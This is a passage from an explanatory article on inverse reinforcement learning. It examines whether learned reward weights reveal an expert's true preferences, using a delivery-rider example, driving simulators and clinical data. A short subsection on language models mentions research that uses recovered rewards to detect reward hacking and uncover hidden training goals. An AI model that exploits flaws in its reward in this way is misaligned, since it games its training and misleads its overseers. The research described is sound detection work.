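where b runs over all the actions. In words, the probability of an action in a state is its share of all the actions that the mixture takes there. (In a state that the mixture never reaches, any action will do.)

The new policy has the same feature expectations for three reasons:

1. Every occupancy measure satisfies a set of linear equations: the expected discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states.
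2. A weighted average of solutions to these equations is also a solution. Syed and colleagues prove that every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy given by the formula.
3. Feature expectations are weighted sums of the occupancy measure, so they are the same for π̂ as for the mixture.

The formula solves the problem at the two junctions. At the first, π̂ turns left or right with equal probability. Only "always left" reaches the junction after a left turn, so π̂ always turns left there. For the same reason, it always turns right after a right turn. The courier never reaches a dead end and doesn't need to remember a coin toss, because the location shows the result.

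Syed and colleagues prefer stationary policies because they are simpler to describe and behave more naturally. With the formula, the rider draws a route each morning instead of once a month. The rider no longer spends a whole month on one route, so under the smaller-score rule the value of each month rises from 0 to 0.43 per day, although the value of each single day is still 0.

The conversion does not recover the expert's habits. It turns the mixture of highway and back streets into one policy and the mixture of main road and no delivery into another, and neither policy takes the park route. It also discards history that a non-linear value may depend on. A rider who strictly alternated between the highway and the back streets would have equal totals every month and a monthly value of 0.5 per day, but a stationary policy cannot alternate unless the state includes yesterday's route. The formula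 also requires the occupancy measures of all the policies, which feature totals alone do not determine.

Syed and colleagues also wrote a linear programme that finds a stationary apprentice without first building a mixture. In their experiments it was up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods. It assumes, as Syed and Schapire did, that no feature has a negative weight, and it maximises the apprentice's smallest lead over the expert on any feature. For all three riders at (0.5, 0.5), it would choose the main road every day, a policy that leads theirs by 0.3 on both features. This policy is better than any of the riders' own, but it does not describe how any of them behaves.

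### Letting a designer choose

A designer who doesn't want a mixture can test the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. Abbeel and Ng note that, by Carathéodory's theorem, the designer needs to test at most k + 1 policies. At least one of them has a value no more than ε below the expert's, but the designer has to find it without knowing the expert's weights.

That choice adds the designer's own preferences. If the list contains the highway and the back streets, a cautious designer may pick the back streets. For a rider with weights of (0.9, 0.1), this policy is worth 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the rider's own behaviour. If the list contains no delivery and the main road, almost any designer would pick the main road, which is better than the rider's behaviour whenever both weights are positive. Here the designer improves on the expert by assuming that saving time and staying safe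 are both good. The 2014 survey describes users who choose informally from a set of policies as making an "implicit trade-off" between the objectives.

Abbeel and Ng selected the policies in their driving experiments by inspection. One of the two researchers had driven the demonstrations, so the selection could draw on knowledge of the intended style that was not in the feature totals. They reported the weights that produced each selected policy, so choosing a different policy would have meant reporting different weights for the same demonstration.

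## What happened when researchers read or reused the weights?

Abbeel and Ng published weights for all five of their driving styles in a table small enough to compare with what the driver was trying to do in each case.

### Five driving styles

In their simulator the car travels at 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic, and cannot slow down. It can steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side, so avoiding a collision sometimes means leaving the road. The two-minute demonstrations covered five styles:

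1. *Nice* puts avoiding collisions first, then prefers the right lane to the middle lane, the middle lane to the left, and any lane to the verge.
2. *Nasty* hits as many cars as possible.
3. *Right lane nice* stays in the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars there.
4. *Right lane nasty* drives on the right verge but comes back to hit cars in the right lane.
5. *Middle lane* stays in the middle lane and ignores all other cars, so it runs into the ones in front.

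Abbeel and Ng published six of the 15 weights for each policy they selected: the collision weight and the five position weights. The last column below is the sum of the five position weights.

| Style | Collision | Left verge | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge | Sum of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 | −0.0001 |
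| 2. Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 | 0.0001 |
| 3. Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 | 0.0000 |
| 4. Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 | 0.0000 |
| 5. Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 | 0.0000 |

Abbeel and Ng's remark that the values "generally make intuitive sense" is fair, though limited. The collision weight is negative for the two drivers who avoided cars and positive for the two who aimed at them. For the driver who ignored other cars, it is tiny compared with the lane weights. In the first style, the position weights also follow the driver's intended order, although the middle lane's weight is only 0.0001 higher than the left lane's.

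### What the signs and sizes reflect

The position weights sum to zero in every style, apart from rounding, because they are proportional to a residual and the five position totals have the same sum for the driver and for any learner. If any position gets a positive weight, another must therefore get a negative one, whatever the driver prefers.

If the driver never used a position, the driver's total for it is zero and the learner's cannot be lower, so the difference cannot be positive. There are eleven such cases in the five demonstrations, and all eleven weights are negative. The same rule covers the collision weights in styles 1 and 3, where the driver hit nothing. These signs fit the drivers' intentions, but an observer could have learned as much by noticing that the driver never used those positions or never hit a car.

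The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret. In style 5 the driver spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane and showed no preference between the other two, yet the right lane has a weight of −0.5099 and the left lane −0.2765. Because the driver spent no time in either lane, the ratio of these weights equals the ratio of the time the earlier policies had spent in each, which was about 1.8 times as long in the right lane as in the left.

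The small positive collision weight in style 5 arose in a similar way. The driver was in a collision in 6% of the samples, slightly more often than the mixture of earlier policies. A reader who interpreted the weight as a preference would conclude that this driver slightly liked hitting cars, but the driver's instructions were to ignore them.

In style 4, the driver spent 71% of the time on the right verge and 29% in the right lane, yet the right lane has a slightly larger weight (0.0590 against 0.0564). In style 3, where those shares are reversed, the right lane's weight is larger by 0.0848. If the published weights were the whole reward, the car in style 4 should never use the verge, because a step in the right lane always earns more, and a collision there adds another 0.1079. But the policy computed from the style 4 weights spent 73% of its time on the verge. This must be due to the nine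 distance weights that the table omits, or to the simplified problem that Abbeel and Ng solved to find each policy.

Those nine weights also affect what the collision weight means. Collision is one of ten distance features, and it is on when the distance to the nearest car in the lane is zero. If exactly one of the ten is always on, only the differences among their weights matter, as with the positions, so the collision weight has meaning only relative to the other nine.

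The trade-offs between features are the riskiest thing to infer from the table. In style 1, moving from the right lane to the right verge reduces the reward by 0.0353 per step, and a collision reduces it by 0.0767. Taken literally, the driver would accept one step of collision to avoid a little over two steps on the verge. That is a strange trade-off for someone whose highest priority was not to hit anything, though the missing distance weights might raise the effective penalty for a collision.

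### Clinicians' trade-offs

Abbeel and Ng treated the weights as a by-product, but Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) made them the main result of *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. They wanted to describe how doctors balance a treatment's benefits against its side effects, so that hospitals could compare practices and perhaps revise guidelines. They note that the usual goal is instead to match an expert's performance.

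Bica and colleagues use predicted outcomes as features. Given a patient's history, a model estimates what would happen next under each possible treatment. In their main example, the reward is one weight times the predicted tumour volume plus another times the predicted side effects. A doctor who wants both to be low has two negative weights. If the tumour weight is larger in magnitude, they describe the doctor as treating more aggressively.

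The researchers find the weights with Abbeel and Ng's projection method. Each run starts with random weights and the best policy for them, then follows the method's usual loop. It returns the weights whose best policy had feature expectations closest to the doctor's.

Bica and colleagues first tested their method on simulated patients, where they knew the true weights. They generated 10,000 patient histories from an artificial doctor with weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects, and trained each method ten times. Their method came closest to the true weights. A version with a simpler model of the patients also found the right trade-off, but its weights varied much more from run to run. A version that ignored the patients' histories failed to recover the weights.

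This simulation is better evidence than a plausible-looking table because the true weights were known in advance. It shows that the projection method can return weights close to the true ones. However, Bica and colleagues plotted the recovered weights for only one of the three pairs of true weights they used elsewhere in the simulation. They also did not report how much the weights could change before a different treatment policy became best, so the result does not carry over to other problems.

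The same procedure can fail for the delivery rider from earlier. Suppose the rider always takes the main road and the procedure starts from random weights.

- If the highway, the back streets or no delivery is best under those weights, the procedure ends with equal weights on time saved and safety.
- If the main road is best, which happens for about 19% of random weight pairs between −1 and 1, the match is exact from the start. The procedure as written then returns the random weights it began with.

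Neither answer depends on the rider's own weights.

Bica and colleagues then applied their method to records of 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics, from the MIMIC-III hospital database. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. Both are signs of infection, and the researchers point out that the result agrees with medical guidelines. The learned policy chose the same action as the clinicians 83.4% of the time, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for the other methods.

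Nobody knows the clinicians' true weights, so this is again a judgement that the values make sense. The guidelines support treating temperature as important, but they don't specify its weight. The 83.4% measures how well the policy copies treatments, and several sets of weights could produce the same treatments. The size of each weight also depends on the feature's units, as the rider's weights did when the observer rescaled time saved.

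Bica and colleagues list several limitations, including linear rewards and weights that stay fixed over time, but they do not discuss whether other weights would fit equally well. They say that they are describing how clinicians effectively behave, and that doctors need not calculate a weighted sum. This answers the objection that doctors do not think this way, but it does not help a hospital choose between two equally good descriptions of the same doctor, one as aggressive and the other as cautious.

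The description also assumes that clinicians are close to optimal. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which uses similar hospital records, argues that real demonstrations are far from the ideal expert behavior assumed in the classical theory. It also distinguishes critical decisions, where expert and non-expert clinicians choose differently, from routine ones, where almost any policy would do about as well. Matching routine decisions can raise a policy's accuracy score, even though those decisions reveal very little about what the clinician values.

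### Good imitation with the wrong slope

In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) class Bica and colleagues' method with the other max-margin methods and note that none of them has a unique solution, since even zero weights solve the problem. Their method trains a reward against a discriminator, as in adversarial imitation, and gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight.

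Chang and colleagues tested several methods on a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In one version, the true reward was a weighted sum, so linear methods had the right form. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expert's average reward was 0.345, and the two linear adversarial methods each earned 0.343. But as glucose changed, the learned linear reward moved in the opposite direction from the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the methods they plotted captured the correct trend for all four vital signs. These were adversarial methods, not the projection method, but the results show that good performance can reveal little about a particular weight, even when the reward has the correct form.

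Chang and colleagues also studied 9,404 intensive-care stays of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. A linear reward and a curved one matched the clinicians' actions almost equally well, at 74.8% and 74.7%. The linear reward was higher for lower blood pressure, although the treatments are meant to raise it, and higher for deep coma than for full consciousness. Its policy gave patients fluids but never vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, while the clinicians used both.

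The main problem here was probably the linear form of the reward, rather than there being many equally good weights to choose from. Many vital signs should stay in a middle range, which a linear reward cannot express. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model compensated by reversing the signs of the weights on correlated features. They conclude that matching accuracy is a poor measure of a learned reward and that experts must be able to inspect the reward itself.

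However, if readers accept the plausible parts of a reward and explain away the rest, inspection mostly confirms what clinical guidelines already say. Chang and colleagues counted it in a curve's favour when it agreed with the guidelines, but when a curve rewarded a systolic blood pressure of 200, they attributed this to the way their model draws curves. They may well be right both times.

### Explaining language models

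Researchers have since used learned rewards to explain how language models behave, particularly models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide training. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the trained model's answers as expert demonstrations and fits a reward that scores non-toxic answers above toxic ones by a margin. It presents this as a way to recover the hidden goals of the training. *IR³* (2026) uses a recovered reward to detect and explain reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward it was trained on.

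These methods compare individual answers instead of matching feature expectations, so the earlier arithmetic about residuals does not apply to them. Other rewards may still fit equally well, a problem that Bica and colleagues left out but these papers acknowledge. *Insights from the Inverse* lists non-identifiability among the weaknesses it found, and *IR³* notes that several rewards can lead to the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which reconstructs rewards from pairs of answers, calls non-identifiability a central limitation of the whole approach. It tries to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or cannot rank clearly.

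### When the main road closes

A learned reward matters more when someone uses it to choose new behaviour than when it only explains past behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* proposes using one to choose treatments in intensive care. Doctors had helped to choose the components of a reward for taking patients off ventilators and setting sedative doses, but the seven weights were still hard to set. The plan was to learn them from clinicians' past cases with an apprenticeship algorithm, then optimise a treatment policy for the resulting reward.

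If the new policy faces the same options as the expert, ambiguity in the weights may not matter. For the main-road rider, the projection method produced weights in the ratio 1:3 from one starting policy and 3:1 from another (time saved first). With either set of weights, the best policy takes the main road and performs perfectly, so no test on the existing routes would show that the weights differ.

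Once the main road closes, the two sets of weights lead to different routes, and a robot that learned (0.25, 0.75) takes the back streets instead of the highway. If the rider's true weights are (0.75, 0.25), the highway is worth 0.75 and the back streets 0.25, so the robot gets a third of the reward it could have had.

A smaller change does less damage. Suppose roadworks slow traffic on the main road without closing it, while its safety stays at 0.8. The true weights are again (0.75, 0.25), and the robot has learned (0.25, 0.75).

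| Time saved on the main road | Truly best option | Its value | Robot's choice | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no roadworks) | Main road | 0.80 | Main road | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | Main road | 0.7625 | Main road | 0.7625 |
| 0.65 | Highway | 0.75 | Main road | 0.6875 |
| 0.50 | Highway | 0.75 | Back streets | 0.25 |
| Closed | Highway | 0.75 | Back streets | 0.25 |

The loss is zero at first, then small, then large once the robot switches to the wrong alternative. A few successful trials under light roadworks would be little evidence of how the robot would perform under a full closure. The matching guarantee doesn't cover that case either, because it compares policies in the environment where the expert worked, and no policy can match the expert's totals after the road has closed.

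Adding an option causes the same problem as closing one. Suppose the transport planner is considering a cycle lane that would score 0.5 on time saved and 1 on safety. With weights of (0.25, 0.75), the lane is worth 0.875 and the rider would switch to it from the main road. With weights of (0.75, 0.25), it is worth 0.625 and the rider would never use it. The planner's decision would therefore depend on where the algorithm happened to start.

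Abbeel and Ng's published weights have the same weakness. If someone reused the style 5 weights on a motorway with the middle lane closed, the best remaining position would be the left verge, at −0.0108, compared with −0.2765 for the left lane and −0.5099 for the right lane. The car would therefore leave the road, which the driver never did in the demonstration. The verge has only a small negative weight because the earlier policies seldom went there. The missing distance weights could reverse this ranking only if some of them were large. If the published weights come from the max-margin method, which limits the length of the whole vector to 1, none of the missing weights can be larger than about 0.05.

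### Tests on new roads

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) explicitly aimed to learn a reward that would transfer to new environments. Their method combines simple features, such as "fast" and "near a police car", into new ones. They argued that a reward built from these new features could be reused in any environment where the simple features still make sense.

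They compared it with earlier methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, on a simulated highway and recorded videos of the learned policies on a stretch of road not used for training. One of the two driving styles was "lawful", which meant not speeding in the right lane. Their results for this style include the share of the expert's actions that each policy predicted wrongly and the distance between the two sets of feature expectations.

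| Method | Wrong predictions | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| Levine and colleagues | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Abbeel and Ng's method did little better than random driving. The gap was similarly narrow for the "outlaw" style, which speeds except near police cars. The method's feature distance there was 0.164, compared with 0.184 for random driving.

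Abbeel and Ng's method never came close to matching the expert, as its feature distance shows, so the guarantee did not apply and there was little reason to expect its weights to explain anything. This result therefore does not prove that feature-matching rewards fail to transfer. Levine and colleagues attribute the failure of a boosted version of maximum margin planning, another margin-based method, to a large number of irrelevant features, which may also have hurt Abbeel and Ng's method.

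Summary measures can hide differences in behavior. When Levine and colleagues started the boosted method with a speed feature, its lawful policy matched the expert's average speed of 2.410. But in the videos, that policy sometimes sped in the right lane, and the outlaw policy often sped near police cars.

Levine, Popović and Koltun measured transfer more directly in a follow-up, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They trained each method in one environment, then used the learned reward to find the best policy in four new ones. They knew the true reward, so they could calculate how much value each policy lost. They repeated every test eight times. On the highway, the true reward favoured driving as fast as possible but penalised going at more than double the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle.

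With features divided into discrete steps, Levine and colleagues' new method was only modestly better than earlier ones on the training road, but much better on new roads. They concluded that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward for the training road but expressed it through the wrong features. As in the roadworks example, a reward can look adequate until the setting changes.

The comparison by Levine and colleagues is still indirect evidence about feature matching. The earlier methods they included were their own 2010 method and two versions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a probabilistic approach. They also tested Abbeel and Ng's projection method but moved its results to a supplement because other methods consistently did better. They chose tasks that are hard for any linear reward, and expected a linear method with good features to do about as well as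 theirs. So the failures on new roads come mostly from missing or badly chosen features. To isolate ambiguity in the weights, an experimenter would need to give the learner the correct features, confirm that it closely matches the expert's feature expectations, and only then change the road.

Researchers are still working on reward transfer. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers recordings of drivers on a closed test track and a car that must then drive on city streets. It treats the transferred reward as defined only once the researcher has fixed a normalisation, a rule for choosing one reward among equivalent ones. It recommends taking the city into account while learning from the track, rather than learning a reward first and then applying it to the city.

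## Do other methods recover a unique weighting?

Several later methods return a single weight vector. Some add a rule for choosing among weightings that explain the expert's behaviour equally well, but the rule contains no information about the expert. Others assume that the expert's mistakes follow a particular pattern, so the mistakes provide evidence about the weights.

### Rules that pick one answer

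Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds a rule. It requires the expert to beat every alternative by some margin, and returns the shortest weight vector that achieves this:

minimise ½‖w‖₂²

subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ + ℓ(μ) for every alternative μ.

The designer supplies the required lead ℓ(μ), which grows with the difference between the alternative and the expert's behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe this as the method's refinement of Ng and Russell's margin. The full method also lets a noisy expert miss some of the margins but penalises the misses. The squared length is a *regulariser*, a penalty on large weights, and it makes the answer unique. If two different vectors of equal length both met the constraints, their midpoint would also meet them and be shorter.

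Suppose the required lead over no delivery is 1 for the rider who always takes the main road. The other two leads determine the weights.

| Required lead over highway | Required lead over back streets | Weights (time saved, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1.67, 1.67) |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 3) |
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) |

All three rows describe the same rider. A designer who thinks the highway differs more from the main road than the back streets do will get weights that favour safety.

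Researchers have proposed many other rules. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, observe that there is generally no consensus on how to choose among the rewards that fit. Their problem is harder than the rider's because the reward can vary over time. One of their rules picks the reward that changes at the fewest moments, and they give an efficient algorithm that finds it exactly. This rule makes sense when the designer already has reason to believe that the expert's preferences seldom change.

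Lazzati and Metelli consider a designer who needs a policy for a new environment when many rewards fit the behaviour seen in the old one. They sort existing methods into three groups. Suppose the main road closes, the rider's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the weight on time saved could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

- A *best-case* method takes any reward that fits and plans with it. If it happens to pick (0.75, 0.25), it sends the new rider down the highway, which loses 0.6 if the true weights are (0.2, 0.8).
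- A *worst-case* method minimises the largest possible loss. It tosses a coin between the highway and the back streets, and never loses more than 0.3 on average.
- An *average-case* method minimises the average loss over all the rewards that fit, after the designer has decided how much each of them should count.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, but they found a problem with the usual method, which counts every reward between −1 and 1 equally. They proved that it can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the expert. The same thing happens with the rider's weights. If we draw both weights uniformly between −1 and 1, the highway is the best option 28% of the time, the back streets 28%, no delivery 25% and the main road only 19%.

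They change the shape of the set of rewards so that every deterministic policy is equally likely. The average of the rewards that fit the expert, which they call the *centroid*, then has a simple formula. For an optimal, deterministic expert, it is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there, after rescaling. When they reversed the effect of the movement actions in grid simulations, an agent planning with the centroid mostly tried to repeat the expert's moves.

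For the main-road rider, the centroid gives 1 to the main road and 0 to everything else. This answer is unique, but it contains no exchange rate between time and safety. If the main road closes, the centroid doesn't rank the highway above staying at home, because it doesn't use the two features.

### Mistakes as evidence

*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, replaces the assumption that the expert always chooses the best option. It assumes that better options are more likely and that no option is impossible. For the rider's daily choice, let fᵢ be the features of option i. Then

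P(i) = exp(w · fᵢ) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σⱼ exp(w · fⱼ).

Dividing by Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The observer looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Over n days, the logarithm of their probability, divided by n, is

L(w) = w · μ_E − log Z(w),

and its gradient is

μ_E − Σⱼ P(j) fⱼ = μ_E − μ(w),

where μ(w) is the model's own feature expectations. L is concave, so it reaches its maximum exactly where the gradient is zero, which is where the model's feature expectations match the expert's.

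The gradient is the residual that the projection method uses as its weights, but a maximum-entropy learner repeatedly adds a small multiple of it to its existing weights. The weights therefore keep their values when the residual reaches zero. If the maximum is unique, the final weights also don't depend on the starting point. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect the predicted choices, because the weight adjusts to compensate. For example, if the observer halves the scale for time saved, the weight on that feature doubles.

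Suppose a rider's average totals are (0.6, 0.6). The options and the totals are symmetric, so the two weights must be equal, w = (a, a). Matching either feature requires

(exp(a) + 0.8 exp(1.6a)) / (1 + 2 exp(a) + exp(1.6a)) = 0.6,

which simplifies to exp(1.6a) = 3 + exp(a). The solution is a ≈ 1.13. With weights of (1.13, 1.13), the model predicts the main road on 46% of days, the highway and the back streets on 23% each, and no delivery on 8%. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies inside the attainable set, so no non-zero weights would make an error-free rider end up there.

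The method can also recover an unequal trade-off. A rider with weights of (3, 1) who errs in the assumed way takes the highway on 42% of days but the back streets on only 6%. The average totals are about (0.82, 0.46), and only weights of (3, 1) match them. The ratio can be recovered because the rider makes one mistake much more often than the other.

Gleave and Toyer derive the same model differently. Among all the policies that match the expert's totals, they choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. The weights appear as Lagrange multipliers, which measure how fast the highest possible entropy falls as each required total rises. For the rider at (0.6, 0.6), raising the required time saved from 0.60 to 0.61 would lower the highest possible entropy by about 0.012, roughly the weight of 1.13 times the change of 0.01. This derivation does not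 assume that the expert wants anything, so the multipliers estimate the expert's preferences only if the expert actually chooses according to the formula.

In longer tasks, the probability of an action depends on its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, including the expert's own later randomness. Rawat and Rust present entropy maximisation and maximum likelihood as equivalent here too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) qualify this in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but with a finite number of recordings they agree exactly only if the environment is deterministic. If it is random, the matching problem is still convex, but the likelihood problem generally is not.

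Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in held-out data. That is good evidence that the model describes drivers' choices, though other rewards could make the same predictions.

### When the weights are unique

The model has a single finite answer when two conditions hold, the first of which concerns the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a set of directions along which the matching objective has no curvature. They also show that this set does not depend on the weights, so the observer can find the undetermined directions from the features and the environment alone.

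No two weightings predict the same odds for the rider's four options. But if only the highway and the back streets existed, time saved and safety would always sum to 1, and the odds between the two routes would depend only on w₁ − w₂. Weights of (1, 0) and (3, 2) would then predict the same odds, although one rider cares nothing for safety and the other would give up three units of safety for two of time saved. The overall level of the five position weights in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator is undetermined for the same reason.

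The other condition is that the expert's totals lie inside the attainable set, away from its boundary, because the model gives every option a positive probability. The rider who always takes the main road violates this condition. The model predicts the main road on 91% of days with weights of (5, 5), 99.5% with (10, 10) and 99.999% with (20, 20). Scaling up these weights always improves the fit, so there is no finite solution. The direction of the weights is not determined either, because scaling up any weights strictly inside the cone of consistent weights, such as (3, 1), also pushes the probability towards 100%.

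A rider who takes only the main road and the highway, each on some days, is on an edge. The weights grow without limit here too, but their ratio approaches 4:1, as it did for the error-free rider.

Many programs limit the size of the weights to keep them finite, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do in their analysis. The main-road rider then has a unique best-fitting vector, whose two weights are equal by symmetry. A rider whose true ratio was 3:1 would get the same vector, so with the limit the method is again a rule for picking one answer.

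So maximum-entropy learning is least informative about the reliable experts a trainer would most like to copy, because it gets the most information from varied mistakes.

### What a confidence interval covers

When both conditions hold, ordinary statistics can measure the uncertainty in the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recall the classical result that, with many recordings, the estimated weights follow a bell curve around the best-fitting weights, as long as the best-fitting weights lie inside the size limit. For the rider at (0.6, 0.6), 100 days of data would give each weight a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.65. The ratio of the weights would lie between about 0.57 and 1.76, a threefold range, compared with the sixteenfold range for the rider who never errs.

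The new result for finite samples shows that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. No method can do substantially better if the environment is deterministic and the model is right. However, this error measure gives little importance to differences in the weights that barely affect behaviour, so a trade-off that seldom affects the expert's choices can remain very uncertain even when the error is small.

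*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives intervals under weaker assumptions. The reward need not be a weighted sum, and flexible machine-learning methods can estimate the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. The paper gives intervals for the difference in value between two policies in the expert's own environment, which doesn't require a unique reward. It also gives intervals for the coefficients of a reward that the researcher has made unique with an extra assumption. But it still assumes that the expert chooses by the exponential rule.

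The recovered weights depend heavily on that rule. Suppose a rider's true weights are in the ratio 3:1, and the rider takes the best option, the main road, on nine days out of ten and picks one of the four options at random on the tenth. The rider then takes the main road on 92.5% of days and each other option on 2.5%. The average totals are (0.765, 0.765), and the maximum-entropy weights that match them are about (4.55, 4.55), a ratio of 1:1.

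After 1,000 days, a standard 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.95 to 1.05, which excludes the true ratio of 3. More data would narrow the interval further, because the estimate is converging on the weights that best fit the wrong model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees apply when the model is wrong, but then they cover the best-fitting weights rather than the expert's.

An observer who has only the totals would see a perfect match. One who has the daily choices could notice that this rider stays at home once in 40 days, while the fitted model predicts about once in 1,650.

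### Bayesian inference and the prior

Bayesian methods don't have to settle on one weighting. They start with a *prior*, a probability for each possible reward before seeing the expert, and multiply it by the probability of the recorded choices under that reward. Rescaling the results gives the *posterior*, a distribution over rewards. Rawat and Rust credit Ramachandran and Amir (2007) with the first such method for inverse reinforcement learning. It draws random samples from the posterior because calculating the whole distribution is usually impractical. Gleave and Toyer see an advantage in keeping every compatible reward that the prior allows, but note that the approach is hard to scale beyond simple environments.

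A distribution over weights describes the main-road rider better than a single vector does, but its shape depends on how careful the observer thinks the rider is. In the exponential model, larger weights represent a more careful rider, who makes fewer mistakes. The table compares equal weights with weights in the ratio 3:1 after the rider has taken the main road every day for 30 days.

| Sum of the two weights | Chance of main road each day, ratio 1:1 | Chance of main road each day, ratio 3:1 | Odds from 30 days in favour of 1:1 |
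|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.5% | 73% | About 10,000 to 1 |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 92% | About 11 to 1 |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | About 1 to 1 |

If the observer is sure that the weights sum to 20, a month of identical days is overwhelming evidence against 3:1, because a rider with that ratio would have slipped onto the highway several times. If the sum is 200, the month provides almost no evidence for choosing between 3:1 and 1:1. An observer who began by thinking 3:1 nine times as likely as 1:1, or the reverse, will still think so. The recordings cannot show how careful the rider is, since a month without slips fits any sufficiently large sum. The observer has to rely on the prior to judge how careful the rider is and, if the rider is very careful, how probable each remaining ratio is.

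Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's margin method, one of the rules described earlier, gives the most probable reward under a Bayesian prior that favours rewards with many zeros. A designer who uses this method is in effect using that prior, even without stating it.

Even two standard models of an expert's mistakes can imply different rewards for the same behavior. Ramachandran and Amir's expert makes random errors but values each action as if every later action will be perfect. The maximum-entropy expert takes later randomness into account. Suppose a rider can turn left at a junction to reach one route, or right to reach a fork between two others. Over many days, the rider uses all three routes equally. Under the maximum-entropy model, the three routes are worth the same. Under Ramachandran and Amir's model, a rider who valued the routes equally would turn left half the time. This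 rider turns left only a third of the time, so the left-hand route must be worth 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) less than each of the others. Both models fit the rider's choices, so those choices can't show which model is right.

### How economists fix the scale

Economists have estimated models like these for decades under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, and they interpret the results as preferences. In their version, the rider always chooses the best option, but each option's value includes an extra amount that only the rider sees. This amount changes from day to day, because of a headwind on the highway, for example. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if these extra amounts are independent across options and days and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this model predicts exactly the same behaviour as the maximum-entropy one.

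We therefore can't tell the two stories apart from any recording. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the rider, because a day on the back streets might be an error to correct or a sensible response to the wind. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' story, since they see no clear reason for people to care about the entropy of their own choices. They also call the distribution restrictive and say that independence is assumed because it makes the calculations easier. Under that assumption, if one injury keeps a rider off the highway for a month, the model counts 30 separate pieces of evidence against the highway.

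The economists contribute to the problem of uniqueness mainly by stating their *normalisations*, the assumptions that fix whatever behaviour does not determine. One such assumption fixes the overall scale. *Efficient Inference* points out that nobody can separate the size of the rewards from the amount of randomness, so researchers set the randomness to 1 and measure rewards in those units. This leaves the ratios within one person's weights unchanged, but a rider whose weights are twice as large as another's may care twice as much about everything, or may just be more consistent.

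Another normalisation deals with rewards that differ only in when they arrive. Suppose a courier often stops to charge an electric bike. The courier might enjoy charging or might do it only to make later deliveries. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of the ambiguity: a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the expert takes each action always reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Under this reward, the courier would like charging for its own sake, which could wrongly predict frequent stops even after the firm bought bikes that never needed charging.

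A short list of features can remove this ambiguity if those features cannot represent a preference for charging. With a more flexible reward, economists usually pick one action in each state, called the *anchor*, and assume its reward is known. Given the transition probabilities and the discount factor, the expert's choice probabilities then determine every other reward.

Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are right. The anchor doesn't exclude any pattern of behaviour, so it can't make the model fit worse. But it selects one reward from many that fit, and those rewards can lead to different predictions if the environment changes.

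Rawat and Rust describe an application in which the anchor is easy to defend. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read serialised fiction in paid episodes. A reader can stop at any time, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. They then used the estimated rewards to simulate different prices, and found that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free would keep people reading and raise revenue.

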